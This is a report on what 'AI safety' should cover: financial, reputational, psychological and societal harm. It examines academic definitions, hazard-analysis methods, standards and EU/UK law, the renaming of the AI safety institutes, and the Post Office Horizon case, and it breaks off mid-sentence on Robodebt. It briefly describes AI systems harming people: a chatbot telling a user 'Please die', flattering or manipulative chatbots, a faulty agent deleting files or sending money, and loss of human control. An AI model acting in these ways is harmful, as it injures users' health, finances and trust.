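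An article by Habli and McDermid suggests what "causally relevant" could mean. They ask which of six imagined AI systems raise a safety problem. A car that misreads stop signs and crashes raises one under any definition. A screening system that underperforms for patients with dark skin qualifies because the final outcome is bodily harm. A clinical tool that weakens trust in doctors' judgement qualifies if engineers include direct causes of bodily harm, and fake news that erodes confidence in regulators qualifies if they include indirect causes. A racially biased sentencing system and AI content that undermines confidence in an election remain doubtful even if engineers include indirect causes.

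Habli and McDermid prefer the version that includes indirect causes. Physical, psychological and environmental harm remain the main concern, and other harms matter because they can lead to these. They think that counting every harm in its own right might overwhelm current methods. A prisoner who serves two extra years because of the sentencing system's biased recommendation has plainly been harmed, but, oddly, this becomes a safety matter only if somebody can link it to an injury or mental suffering.

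### Psychological harm in, societal harm out

Fearnley and colleagues would expand safety to include psychological harm, as something to prevent for its own sake, but would leave societal harm, which they call systemic, to AI ethics.

Fearnley and colleagues object to including societal harm in AI safety mainly because engineers cannot test for it. A safety assessment means identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Societal harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture, the economy and how widely people adopt a system. Reading a chatbot's answers will not show whether trust in elections will fall over the next ten years. Fearnley and colleagues borrow the term "non-testable" for such risks and call the practical problems "intractable". They also share Tasioulas and Albergotti's worry that safety engineering would become overloaded and ill-defined.

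The overload objection is the weaker one, because engineers can bring in other specialists. Fearnley and colleagues themselves recommend that engineers work with mental health professionals on psychological harm, and they say similar collaboration succeeded when environmental damage was added to safety assessments. Engineers could presumably work with economists or political scientists too. The argument therefore depends mostly on testability. Even if societal harm is untestable, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reply that AI safety should not exclude a harm just because it falls outside engineering.

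For psychological harm, Fearnley and colleagues point to better mental health data and assessment tools, and to social media as a precedent. Rules designed for static websites did not address the distress that social media could cause, so legislators began to include psychological harm in online safety law, as the UK did in 2023. This precedent shows that governments are willing to treat psychological harm as a safety matter, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can measure how much a particular product contributes to that harm. For example, Fearnley and colleagues say only that more screen time may partly explain the increase in suicidal behaviour among adolescents.

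They define psychological harm broadly enough to include passing frustration as well as mental illness, because a stricter test, such as a medical diagnosis, would miss much of what users experience. Engineers decide separately whether the risk is acceptable, so a system that causes psychological harm on this definition can still be safe. For example, a chess program that frustrates nearly every beginner can be safe, while a chatbot that makes a few users' depression much worse may not be.

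Separating the two tests makes sense, but it leaves most of the difficulty in the second one, and Fearnley and colleagues don't say how much distress is acceptable. The low threshold also weakens their distinction between safety and ethics. They mention AI systems that falsely accused people of being in debt, and reasonably suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. A false debt demand would then be a safety matter because of the distress, but not because of the money. Discrimination also distresses people, and by the same reasoning almost any wrong to an individual could count as a safety matter.

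One of Fearnley and colleagues' own examples also casts doubt on the idea that psychological harm is the testable kind. Dora is an automated assistant that talks to NHS patients by telephone. A study they cite found considerable benefits, but included a warning that if Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. Testing Dora's conversations would not reveal this harm, because it is an unintended consequence of Dora working well and affects clinicians who may never speak to it.

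### A bow-tie analysis of toxic output

To show how an assessment of psychological harm might work, Fearnley and colleagues use bow-tie analysis, which gets its name from the shape of the diagram. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a fault tree, which traces the causes of an event, joined to an event tree, which traces its consequences. Their example concerns a chatbot that produces abusive or otherwise harmful text:

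1. **Central event.** The analysts choose an event they want to avoid and put it in the middle. Here it is toxic output from the chatbot.
2. **Causes.** On the left they write what could lead to it, such as developers monitoring the system too little.
3. **Preventive controls.** Between the causes and the event they put measures to stop it from happening, such as more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output.
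4. **Consequences.** On the right they write what could follow, in this case minor and major psychological harm.
5. **Reactive controls.** Between the event and its consequences they put measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a user can interact with the chatbot.

More detailed versions include "escalation factors", which are conditions that could make a control fail. For example, people might get around a cap on use by opening a second account, so the analysts would look for a further control to deal with that.

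The diagram makes gaps easy to see. In this example, adversarial testing before release does not make up for poor monitoring afterwards, which still needs its own control. The cap reduces repeated exposure, but it would not have helped the user who asked Google's Gemini a question about households led by grandparents and received an answer that ended "Please die". Fearnley and colleagues suggest stricter caps for vulnerable groups such as children, and algorithms that put psychological safety ahead of keeping users engaged.

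The diagram is meant as a simple illustration and includes no likelihoods or severities, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also doesn't show that psychological harm is easier to assess than societal harm, because analysts can draw a bow-tie for almost anything. One in *The Role of Risk Modeling* has the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent in the middle and global catastrophe on the right. An analyst could also draw one for a wrongly rejected benefit claim, or for a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date.

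The method is at least easy to learn. The interviewers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) explained it in a few sentences to people developing AI agents, then asked each developer to analyse a risk they had tried to reduce. The questions covered the risk's causes, its controls, and what the team had to give up to put each preventive control in place. A small company could do the same without a safety department.

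### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli later examined how "safety" came to include so much. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's term "concept creep", which he introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against somebody with less power. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as exclusion by colleagues and abuse online, which he calls horizontal creep.

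Fearnley and Habli argue that AI has stretched "safety" both vertically and horizontally beyond its traditional engineering definition. They say vertical creep has added milder effects on health, such as anxiety and lower emotional wellbeing, while horizontal creep has added systemic injustice and existential risk.

By this baseline, extinction caused by AI is as new a concern as biased lending. Albergotti could treat social harms as later additions because he began with the phrase "AI safety" and the small group that first used it. If the history begins with engineering, advocates of both the wide and the catastrophic definitions have stretched the word "safety". Engineers have always tried to prevent deaths, though, so extinction is new more in its scale and lack of precedent than in the kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli note that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and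 autonomy, and a future in which people survive but lose control would involve a new kind of harm.

The baseline in this paper also includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, which the group's earlier draft treated as peripheral. If this baseline is right, including mental health, as the IET requests, would be a fairly small change. Including ordinary distress would be a larger change, but the IET does not ask for that.

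Fearnley and Habli list two main benefits of widening the range of harms that safety covers, but they don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. First, developers who consider more kinds of harm get a better picture of how risks interact and which ones they must trade off. Second, because "safe" could now mean many things, developers have to state more exactly which harms they have reduced and for whom, which should make safety cases clearer. The second benefit isn't guaranteed, because a developer can also exploit the vagueness and just say "safe".

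Broadening the meaning of safety has drawbacks, including quarrels between researchers who study social harm and those who study extinction. Some people who work on safe AI also dislike being associated with movements such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. If safety merges with ethics, it becomes harder to decide who is responsible for what and which tests measure safety. Critics of concept creep in general fear that it leads people to treat everyday experience as illness and makes severe cases seem less serious. Fearnley and Habli conclude that people should be explicit about what they mean by safety.

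Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that a hazard in safety work is something that could cause physical, environmental or "increasingly some psychological harm", and ask who should decide what else to include. They are critical of safety arguments for advanced AI that consider only catastrophes. One influential framework sets the threshold for catastrophe at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The paper asks whether giving a system the wrong goal, a well-known hazard, counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches the billions. A chatbot that flatters its users could cause psychological harm far below that level.

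### The four harms under the same tests

The York group's argument suggests four tests for any harm. Engineers should be able to identify it in advance, trace it to the system, measure it and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Other definitions also require a link to the system. For example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in its *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), counts something as AI harm only if it is "directly linked" to an AI system.

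The table applies the tests to the IET's four harms, and its entries are judgements. It splits reputational harm and societal harm into two parts each, because the answers differ so much within them.

| Harm | Identify in advance? | Trace to the system? | Measure? | Judge acceptable or not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss to one person | Yes | Usually, from records | Yes, in money | Partly; the same loss hurts some people more |
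| Damage to a named person's reputation | Yes, by looking for false claims | Partly; it depends who saw and believed them | Poorly | Partly; courts judge individual cases afterwards |
| Damage to the developer's reputation | Yes | Often | Partly | Yes, but the company judges for itself |
| Mental health harm | Partly | Hard for one user, easier across many | Yes for symptoms, less well for slow effects | No agreed limit |
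| Discrimination in the system's decisions | Yes | Yes, by comparing groups | Yes | Disputed, but rules of thumb exist |
| Loss of trust in institutions | Only in outline | Rarely | Trust yes, the system's share of the change no | No agreed limit |

**Financial harm** is the easiest of the four for safety engineers to assess, yet Fearnley and colleagues put economic harm under ethics. They don't distinguish one person's loss from a change in the whole economy, and their objections apply only to the second. Engineers already treat property damage as a safety matter, such as when a robot destroys a car worth £5,000. If a payment system sends £5,000 to the wrong account and the owner never gets it back, the loss is just as easy to find and measure. Nothing about engineers' methods seems to justify treating the two losses differently. Even the catastrophe threshold that Feakins and colleagues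 criticise includes financial damage if it is large enough.

How well engineers can assess **reputational harm** depends on whose reputation is at stake. If a chatbot falsely says that a named person has committed fraud, testers can recognise the error, and the developer may have a record of the answer. It is much harder to learn how many people believed it and how it harmed the victim. A company can track its own reputation more easily through sales and press coverage, but damage to it is a business risk that the company may accept or reject. Formal methods do not ensure that engineers consider other people's reputations. *E-LENS* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method that defines a "loss" as any state that stakeholders find unacceptable, including loss of reputation, so if engineers consult only the company, the analysis will protect the company's image.

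**Mental health harm** is harder to assess than the York group's argument implies. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. It found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users later experienced. One measure, for example, counts how often a language model completes a sentence offensively, which describes a hazard but doesn't show whether a reader was hurt. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The review covered computing research up to February 2024, so it would have missed most clinical studies. But a developer that took its tests from computing papers would mostly be counting bad outputs.

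Harms that develop slowly are also hard to assess. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity and partner in York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, published *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026). It says that a decline in workers' mental health may take much longer to appear than a short-term safety gain and be harder to quantify, so traditional risk management may not be suitable for comparing them. Fearnley and colleagues make a similar point about societal harm. The definition in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) would make measurement harder still, because it includes emotional harm that the person affected does not recognise as harm, which a questionnaire asking users whether the chatbot has upset them would miss.

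Some kinds of **societal harm** are among the easiest to assess, and others are among the hardest. Rismani and colleagues found 198 measures of unfair distribution, such as differences between groups in who gets a loan. Under one rule of thumb, the success rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 75%, and the system fails the test. People can dispute the 80% figure, but the test needs only the system's decisions and the applicants' groups, so this kind of harm is quite testable, arguably more so than depression.

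Rismani and colleagues also found 205 measures of what they call social system harm, but all of them concerned either environmental effects or people's ability to understand a system. None covered socio-economic, political or cultural harm, which supports the York group's objection as it applies to elections and democracy.

Safety engineers may be able to address some harms without tracing each case to a particular product. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue. Governments can limit each car's emissions even though nobody can trace one child's asthma to one car. Similarly, a standard could limit how often a chatbot gives false information about voting, without requiring the developer to prove an effect on turnout. Such a standard would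 need good evidence from other sources that the false information does harm, just as exhaust limits depend on medical research. The proceedings also say that safety discussions concentrate on direct users and neglect other people affected by a system's decisions.

### Hazard analysis of a welfare system

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study in a Dutch city, is the best example of engineers' methods applied to social harm. It examines Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method, which comes from industries such as aviation, treats accidents as failures of control. Eight people from the city government, a municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations took part, and six of them drew on a map of the system in workshops.

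STPA begins with the losses that people want to prevent. Here they included being denied benefits, a decline in the system's performance and being unable to contest a decision. The analysts then map who controls what, from the software up to the city council and parliament, and what information each receives back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, such as a caseworker failing to correct a wrong recommendation. Finally they work out how these actions could combine with other conditions to cause a loss.

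In one scenario, Avola uses an out-of-date record and wrongly recommends refusing a claim. The caseworker assumes that software which "implements the law" must be right, and approves the recommendation. The applicant complains, and the city treats the complaint as a single case. According to the city's own rights assessment, nobody tracked error rates. The same mistake could therefore affect many applicants without anyone noticing a pattern, and one person's financial loss would become a societal harm.

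This is evidence that safety methods can deal with at least some societal harm. De Troya and colleagues found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, and they suggest obvious remedies, such as counting errors and analysing complaints together. But the scenarios are hypothetical and have no probabilities, and the study does not show that anybody wrongly lost benefits. Avola also applies written rules for a single purpose, which makes it far easier to analyse than a chatbot. The ombudsman's staff had doubts too. One said their work was about "the human interest" and that mapping systems was a completely different way of thinking.

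Other researchers have tried to estimate the size of wider risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) covers effects on society as well as on individuals. Because nobody can list every possible harm, its method directs analysts to bottlenecks, meaning the abilities or kinds of access that could make a harm possible or hold it back. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks that included the concentration of power in a few hands. For AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, their average estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5% if current practice continues, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects only how precisely the study measured average opinion, and the true risk could lie well outside it. Such figures may help a government set priorities,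 but the developer of one chatbot could not use them to work out its own share of the risk.

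## How laws, standards and governments define the harms

The IET wants safety assessment to cover more than physical harm. The main international guide to writing safety standards has allowed this since 2014, when its drafters deleted the word "physical" from the definition of harm.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC Guide 51 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. IADC's *Harm*, a glossary entry from a drilling contractors' association, gives the definitions of harm from two editions of the guide. The 1999 edition's definition covers damage to property and the environment as well as "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The 2014 definition omits the word "physical" but is otherwise the same. The British Standards Institution's *PD ISO/IEC GUIDE 51:2014* (2014), the UK edition,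 is listed as current. According to a note on its scope, safety can include long-term health consequences.

The deletion allows the definition to cover mental illness, which damages health whether or not it damages the body. But the guide doesn't name mental illness, so a committee can continue to ignore it. Financial harm fits less well, because a payment sent to the wrong account doesn't damage any object. The list omits reputation, and environmental damage is the only harm it includes beyond those to people and their belongings.

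New wording also takes years to spread. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, adopted it in 2019, and a column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) called the change subtle but very important. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, keeps the "physical injury" wording, though the IEC has been preparing a third edition. The IEC's online dictionary gives inconsistent definitions. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) repeats the 1999 definition, while Electropedia's *harm* (2013) for risk assessment covers "persons, property, and livestock" but leaves out the environment.

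The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines harm much more broadly than any of these. Its glossary of risk terms (OPSS, 2021) describes harm as an adverse impact on individuals, the environment, infrastructure, property, animals or businesses. The definition includes "economic loss", and a note extends it to mental and social harm. This is close to what the IET asked for about three years later. The glossary is not legally binding, however. The UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 do bind producers, and their test for a product is the risk it poses to people's health and safety.

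The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined safety narrowly in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Under the framework, a safe system is one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Safety is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the framework, which also include privacy and fairness. NIST separately lists harms to manage, including lost economic opportunity, psychological harm, discrimination, damage to democratic participation, and an organisation's loss of money or reputation.

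All four of the IET's harms therefore appear in NIST's framework, mostly outside the definition of "safe". However, the only reputational harm it lists is damage to the organisation's own reputation. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would shorten the list of societal harms but leave the definition of "safe" unchanged.

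### Psychological harm in British and European law

Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, harm means "physical or psychological harm" for every part of the Act except the communications offences. The definition includes cumulative harm, such as when an algorithm repeatedly shows someone the same kind of content. Safety engineers find this slow kind of harm hard to measure. The definition also includes harm that people do to themselves or others because of what they have seen.

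The Act has no medical threshold for psychological harm. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce 'psychological harm' online*, argues that such laws do not clearly define the harm they are meant to reduce. A company assessing its service under the Act must therefore decide for itself how much distress counts as harm, as must an engineer using Fearnley and colleagues' broad definition.

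The Act's definition of harm does not include financial, reputational or societal harm. Its provisions on content harmful to children expressly exclude risks from the content's potential financial impact. However, the Act requires services to tackle fraud, which is on its list of priority offences. It therefore covers scams because they are crimes, but not investment tips that are misleading but lawful.

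The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, defines a safe product as one that poses little or no risk to consumers' health and safety. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, broaden this by using the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social wellbeing. They also call for attention to the mental health risks of connected products, especially for children. The regulation's definition of a product refers to an "item" and doesn't mention software, so whether it covers a chatbot sold without a device is open to argument.

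Legislators broadened the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI while drafting it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned AI that used subliminal techniques in a way likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", the same two harms named in the British Act. Article 5 of the final 2024 text also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the harm need only be "significant". A recital gives serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as the main examples.

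The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A sales chatbot that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings by inventing a deadline could well meet all three conditions. The same trick used to sell a €5 phone case would not, because the harm is too small. The distortion can be the system's aim or only its effect, so the ban covers some unintended consequences.

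The AI Act's first article lists health, safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect. Discrimination belongs mainly with fundamental rights, so the Act doesn't describe every harm it covers as a safety issue.

### What the Product Liability Directive compensates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, sets the most exact boundaries. It makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause to individuals, even if the manufacturers were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 instead of after 9 December. Older products stay under rules from 1985.

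A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a safety law, then, and its list of compensable damage is closed:

- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

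The recitals of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) limit psychological damage to harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. This includes mental health harm but not ordinary distress, so the threshold is much higher than in the *Online Safety Act*. The recitals also state that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" should not by themselves trigger liability.

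Pure economic loss means money lost without an injury or damage to property or data. The directive compensates people for lost money only if the loss follows from a kind of damage on its list. Suppose a faulty AI agent has access to someone's computer and bank account. If it deletes his only copies of family photographs, he can claim the cost of recovering them, but he can't do the same for client files. He also can't claim if the agent sends €5,000 to a stranger. If a defect in the agent causes him a diagnosed depression and he misses six months of work, he can claim the lost wages.

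ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that an AI agent causes. The directive does not help them, because it makes the company that sells an agent liable for injuries but not for lost money.

Lawyers have a reason to treat lost money differently from damaged property, because a single software fault can cost a very large number of people money at once. Safety engineers may have no reason to make that distinction. The recitals exclude data used for work on similar grounds, citing the risk of litigation "in an excessive number of cases". This is a reason to limit who can sue, but it doesn't show that developers should not test for financial harm.

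The directive also suggests a workable meaning for the IET's demand that products have "no unintended consequences". A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that it didn't intend the damage, but it usually can by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew. On this reading, developers would be liable for side effects caused by discoverable defects. Member states may drop this defence, and Finland plans to continue without it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of national progress.

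Proving that an AI system made somebody ill will still be difficult. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes proof excessively hard, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The usual ten-year limit on claims becomes 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, which could matter for mental illness.

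The directive's text also does not clearly settle whether its rules cover what a chatbot says. Under the recitals, information is not a product and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, but the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, its developer may argue that the words were information, while the user's lawyers will argue that they were the output of defective software.

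Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were not ready. Late that summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag voted on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that it passed. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog for small businesses, that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Victims in late countries will mostly depend on the old rules for now, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another.

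Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by the same date, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS. A developer in Belfast could therefore face stricter liability than one in Birmingham for the same software.

The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue under national rules for harm that AI causes through somebody's fault. It could have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product directive leaves out, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the parties that usually support the Commission disagree about whether to try again. A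 Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. Product liability already covers that kind of harm, so a recruitment tool that rejects people because of their race would have been a better example.

### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

In November 2023 the UK set up the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body of its kind, and defined its subject about as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances. When the institute set out its approach to evaluations, it listed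 societal impacts among three areas of risk that the government had identified.

A House of Commons committee chair asked Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit for the prime minister, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he replied, citing the societal harms in the Bletchley declaration.

On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government presented the change as part of its work on national security and crime, and announced a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.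 GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the official statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Critics objected that this narrowed a public body's remit through an announcement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". His assurance and the official statement can both be true only if the institute was already doing little work on bias. That's possible, since it mostly tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it would mean that the broad remit of 2023 was partly for show.

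The institute's new remit covers more than physical harm. It includes fraud, which causes financial harm, and child sexual abuse, which causes severe psychological harm. Both are crimes, so the change had more to do with who causes harm than with which kinds of harm matter. The remit clearly covers a fraudster who uses AI to empty somebody's account, but probably not a faulty benefits system that leaves the same person just as poor.

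The new name also doesn't match how some researchers use "safety" and "security". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) follow engineers' traditional division, in which safety concerns accidents and security concerns attacks. They say a medical AI system with built-in biases, for example, may be secure but unsafe. By that division, the new name refers only to attacks, even though the institute still studies what AI systems might do without any attacker.

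By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The phrase is broad enough to include bias, but it doesn't restore what the 2025 statement excluded. The institute has continued some research on society under its new name, including a large 2025 study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

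The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, which seems to leave little room for mental health or discrimination. Yet when the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it also measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It treated misinformation, a societal harm that the White House had just asked NIST to stop mentioning, as a national security matter.

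### The texts compared

Specific laws cover several of the harms that safety texts leave out. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The Defamation Act 2013 covers serious harm to reputation. The IET didn't specify whose reputation it meant, but the Act protects businesses as well as people, although a business can sue only if it has suffered or is likely to suffer serious financial loss.

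Data protection law comes closest to the IET's list. A recital in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after Brexit, names discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation among the possible results of mishandling personal data. It also refers to physical and non-material damage, which can include distress.

The table compares these texts. "Property" means that a text covers damaged belongings but not lost money in general.

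| Text | Financial | Reputational | Mental health | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Property | No | Possible, as damage to health | Environment only |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Property | No | Doubtful | Environment only |
| OPSS glossary | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| NIST's definition of "safe" | Property | No | Possible, as danger to health | Environment only |
| NIST's list of harms to manage | Yes | The organisation's own | Yes | Yes |
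| Online Safety Act's definition of harm | No, but other parts cover fraud | No | Yes, along with milder distress | No |
| General Product Safety Regulation | No | No | Yes, in the recitals | No |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Yes, in a recital | Not named | Yes, in a recital | Only as harm to groups of people |
| Product Liability Directive | Property, private data and losses that follow from covered damage | No | Yes, if medically recognised | No |
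| GDPR | Yes, in a recital | Yes, in a recital | As non-material damage | Discrimination, in a recital |

Lawmakers have widened the concept of safety to include only one of the four harms, mental health. It now appears in European product safety and product liability law, and in the British law on online safety, so on this point the IET is mostly asking for engineering standards to match existing law. Legislators usually protect people from lost money, ruined reputations and discrimination through consumer, defamation, equality or data protection law instead, and the Product Liability Directive expressly excludes discrimination and pure economic loss.

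That gives some support to Albergotti's view that different problems need different institutions, and to the York group's preference for dealing with social harm under another name. But it doesn't show that the other laws can replace a safety assessment. Defamation law mostly applies after the damage is done. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased hiring tool will usually have a claim against the employer, who may know very little about how the tool works. Data protection law can require an assessment in advance, but the duty falls on whoever decides how to use the personal data, often the developer's customer.

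AI developers may have no general duty to look for financial or reputational harm in advance, even where a victim could sue afterwards. The main exception is the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require developers of products such as hiring tools to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before sale. Most chatbots and many other products fall outside those rules.

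## Case reports of financial, societal, reputational and psychological harm

Lost money and ruined reputations can lead to illness and death. Two public inquiries have documented this, one into the UK Post Office's accounting software and the other into an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, though neither system was AI. The evidence on chatbots is less settled. One court has ruled on a false accusation that ChatGPT produced, but the lawsuits over young people's suicides have not yet produced a finding on what caused the deaths.

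### False shortfalls at the Post Office

The Post Office began using Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, around 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, recorded their transactions on it, and it calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster liable. Some shortfalls were not real. For example, if a fault recorded a £2,000 deposit twice, the branch would appear £2,000 short although no cash was missing.

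The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to its summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), some people were held responsible for small sums, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed. Some had their reputations damaged, and some died before they received compensation. The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers note in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025) that the volume also covers people who became seriously ill or lost their jobs.

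The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted. The inquiry found that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, ten of whom attempted it, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves.

The number of deaths is uncertain, partly because of how the inquiry obtained it. In March 2025 the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, asked the Post Office how many people it knew of who appeared to have taken their own lives because of a false shortfall. The Post Office holds a lot of information through its compensation schemes, according to the website Post Office Scandal. But it may not know about families who never contacted it, so the true number could be higher. The number could also be lower, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can know what would have happened to these people without Horizon.

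The inquiry was more certain about the missed warning. Williams was satisfied that Post Office staff, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). He also concluded that the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The Post Office did not honestly report Horizon's known errors to subpostmasters, their lawyers and the courts.

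Anyone checking the accounting software for financial harm would have started with false shortfalls. A check for physical hazards would have missed them, because a wrong number in a set of accounts injures nobody directly. A good test of fitness for purpose would also have started with false shortfalls, even if the testers used the narrowest definition of safety, because accounting software that reports losses that never happened does not do its job.

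The test would have had to cover how the Post Office used the figures. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software shows a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. This is a good record for bookkeeping, provided somebody investigates and corrects each discrepancy. But if each false shortfall leads to a prosecution, an innocent person goes to court every month. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams said the suffering resulted from "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy, which is a fault in how people used the system as well as in the software.

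The inquiry cannot show how often accounting software ruins people, because governments set up inquiries after disasters and nobody investigates similar errors that a bookkeeper corrected.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find supposed overpayments of benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the department compared these reports with tax records by spreading a person's income for the year evenly across the fortnights. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, calls this method flawed.

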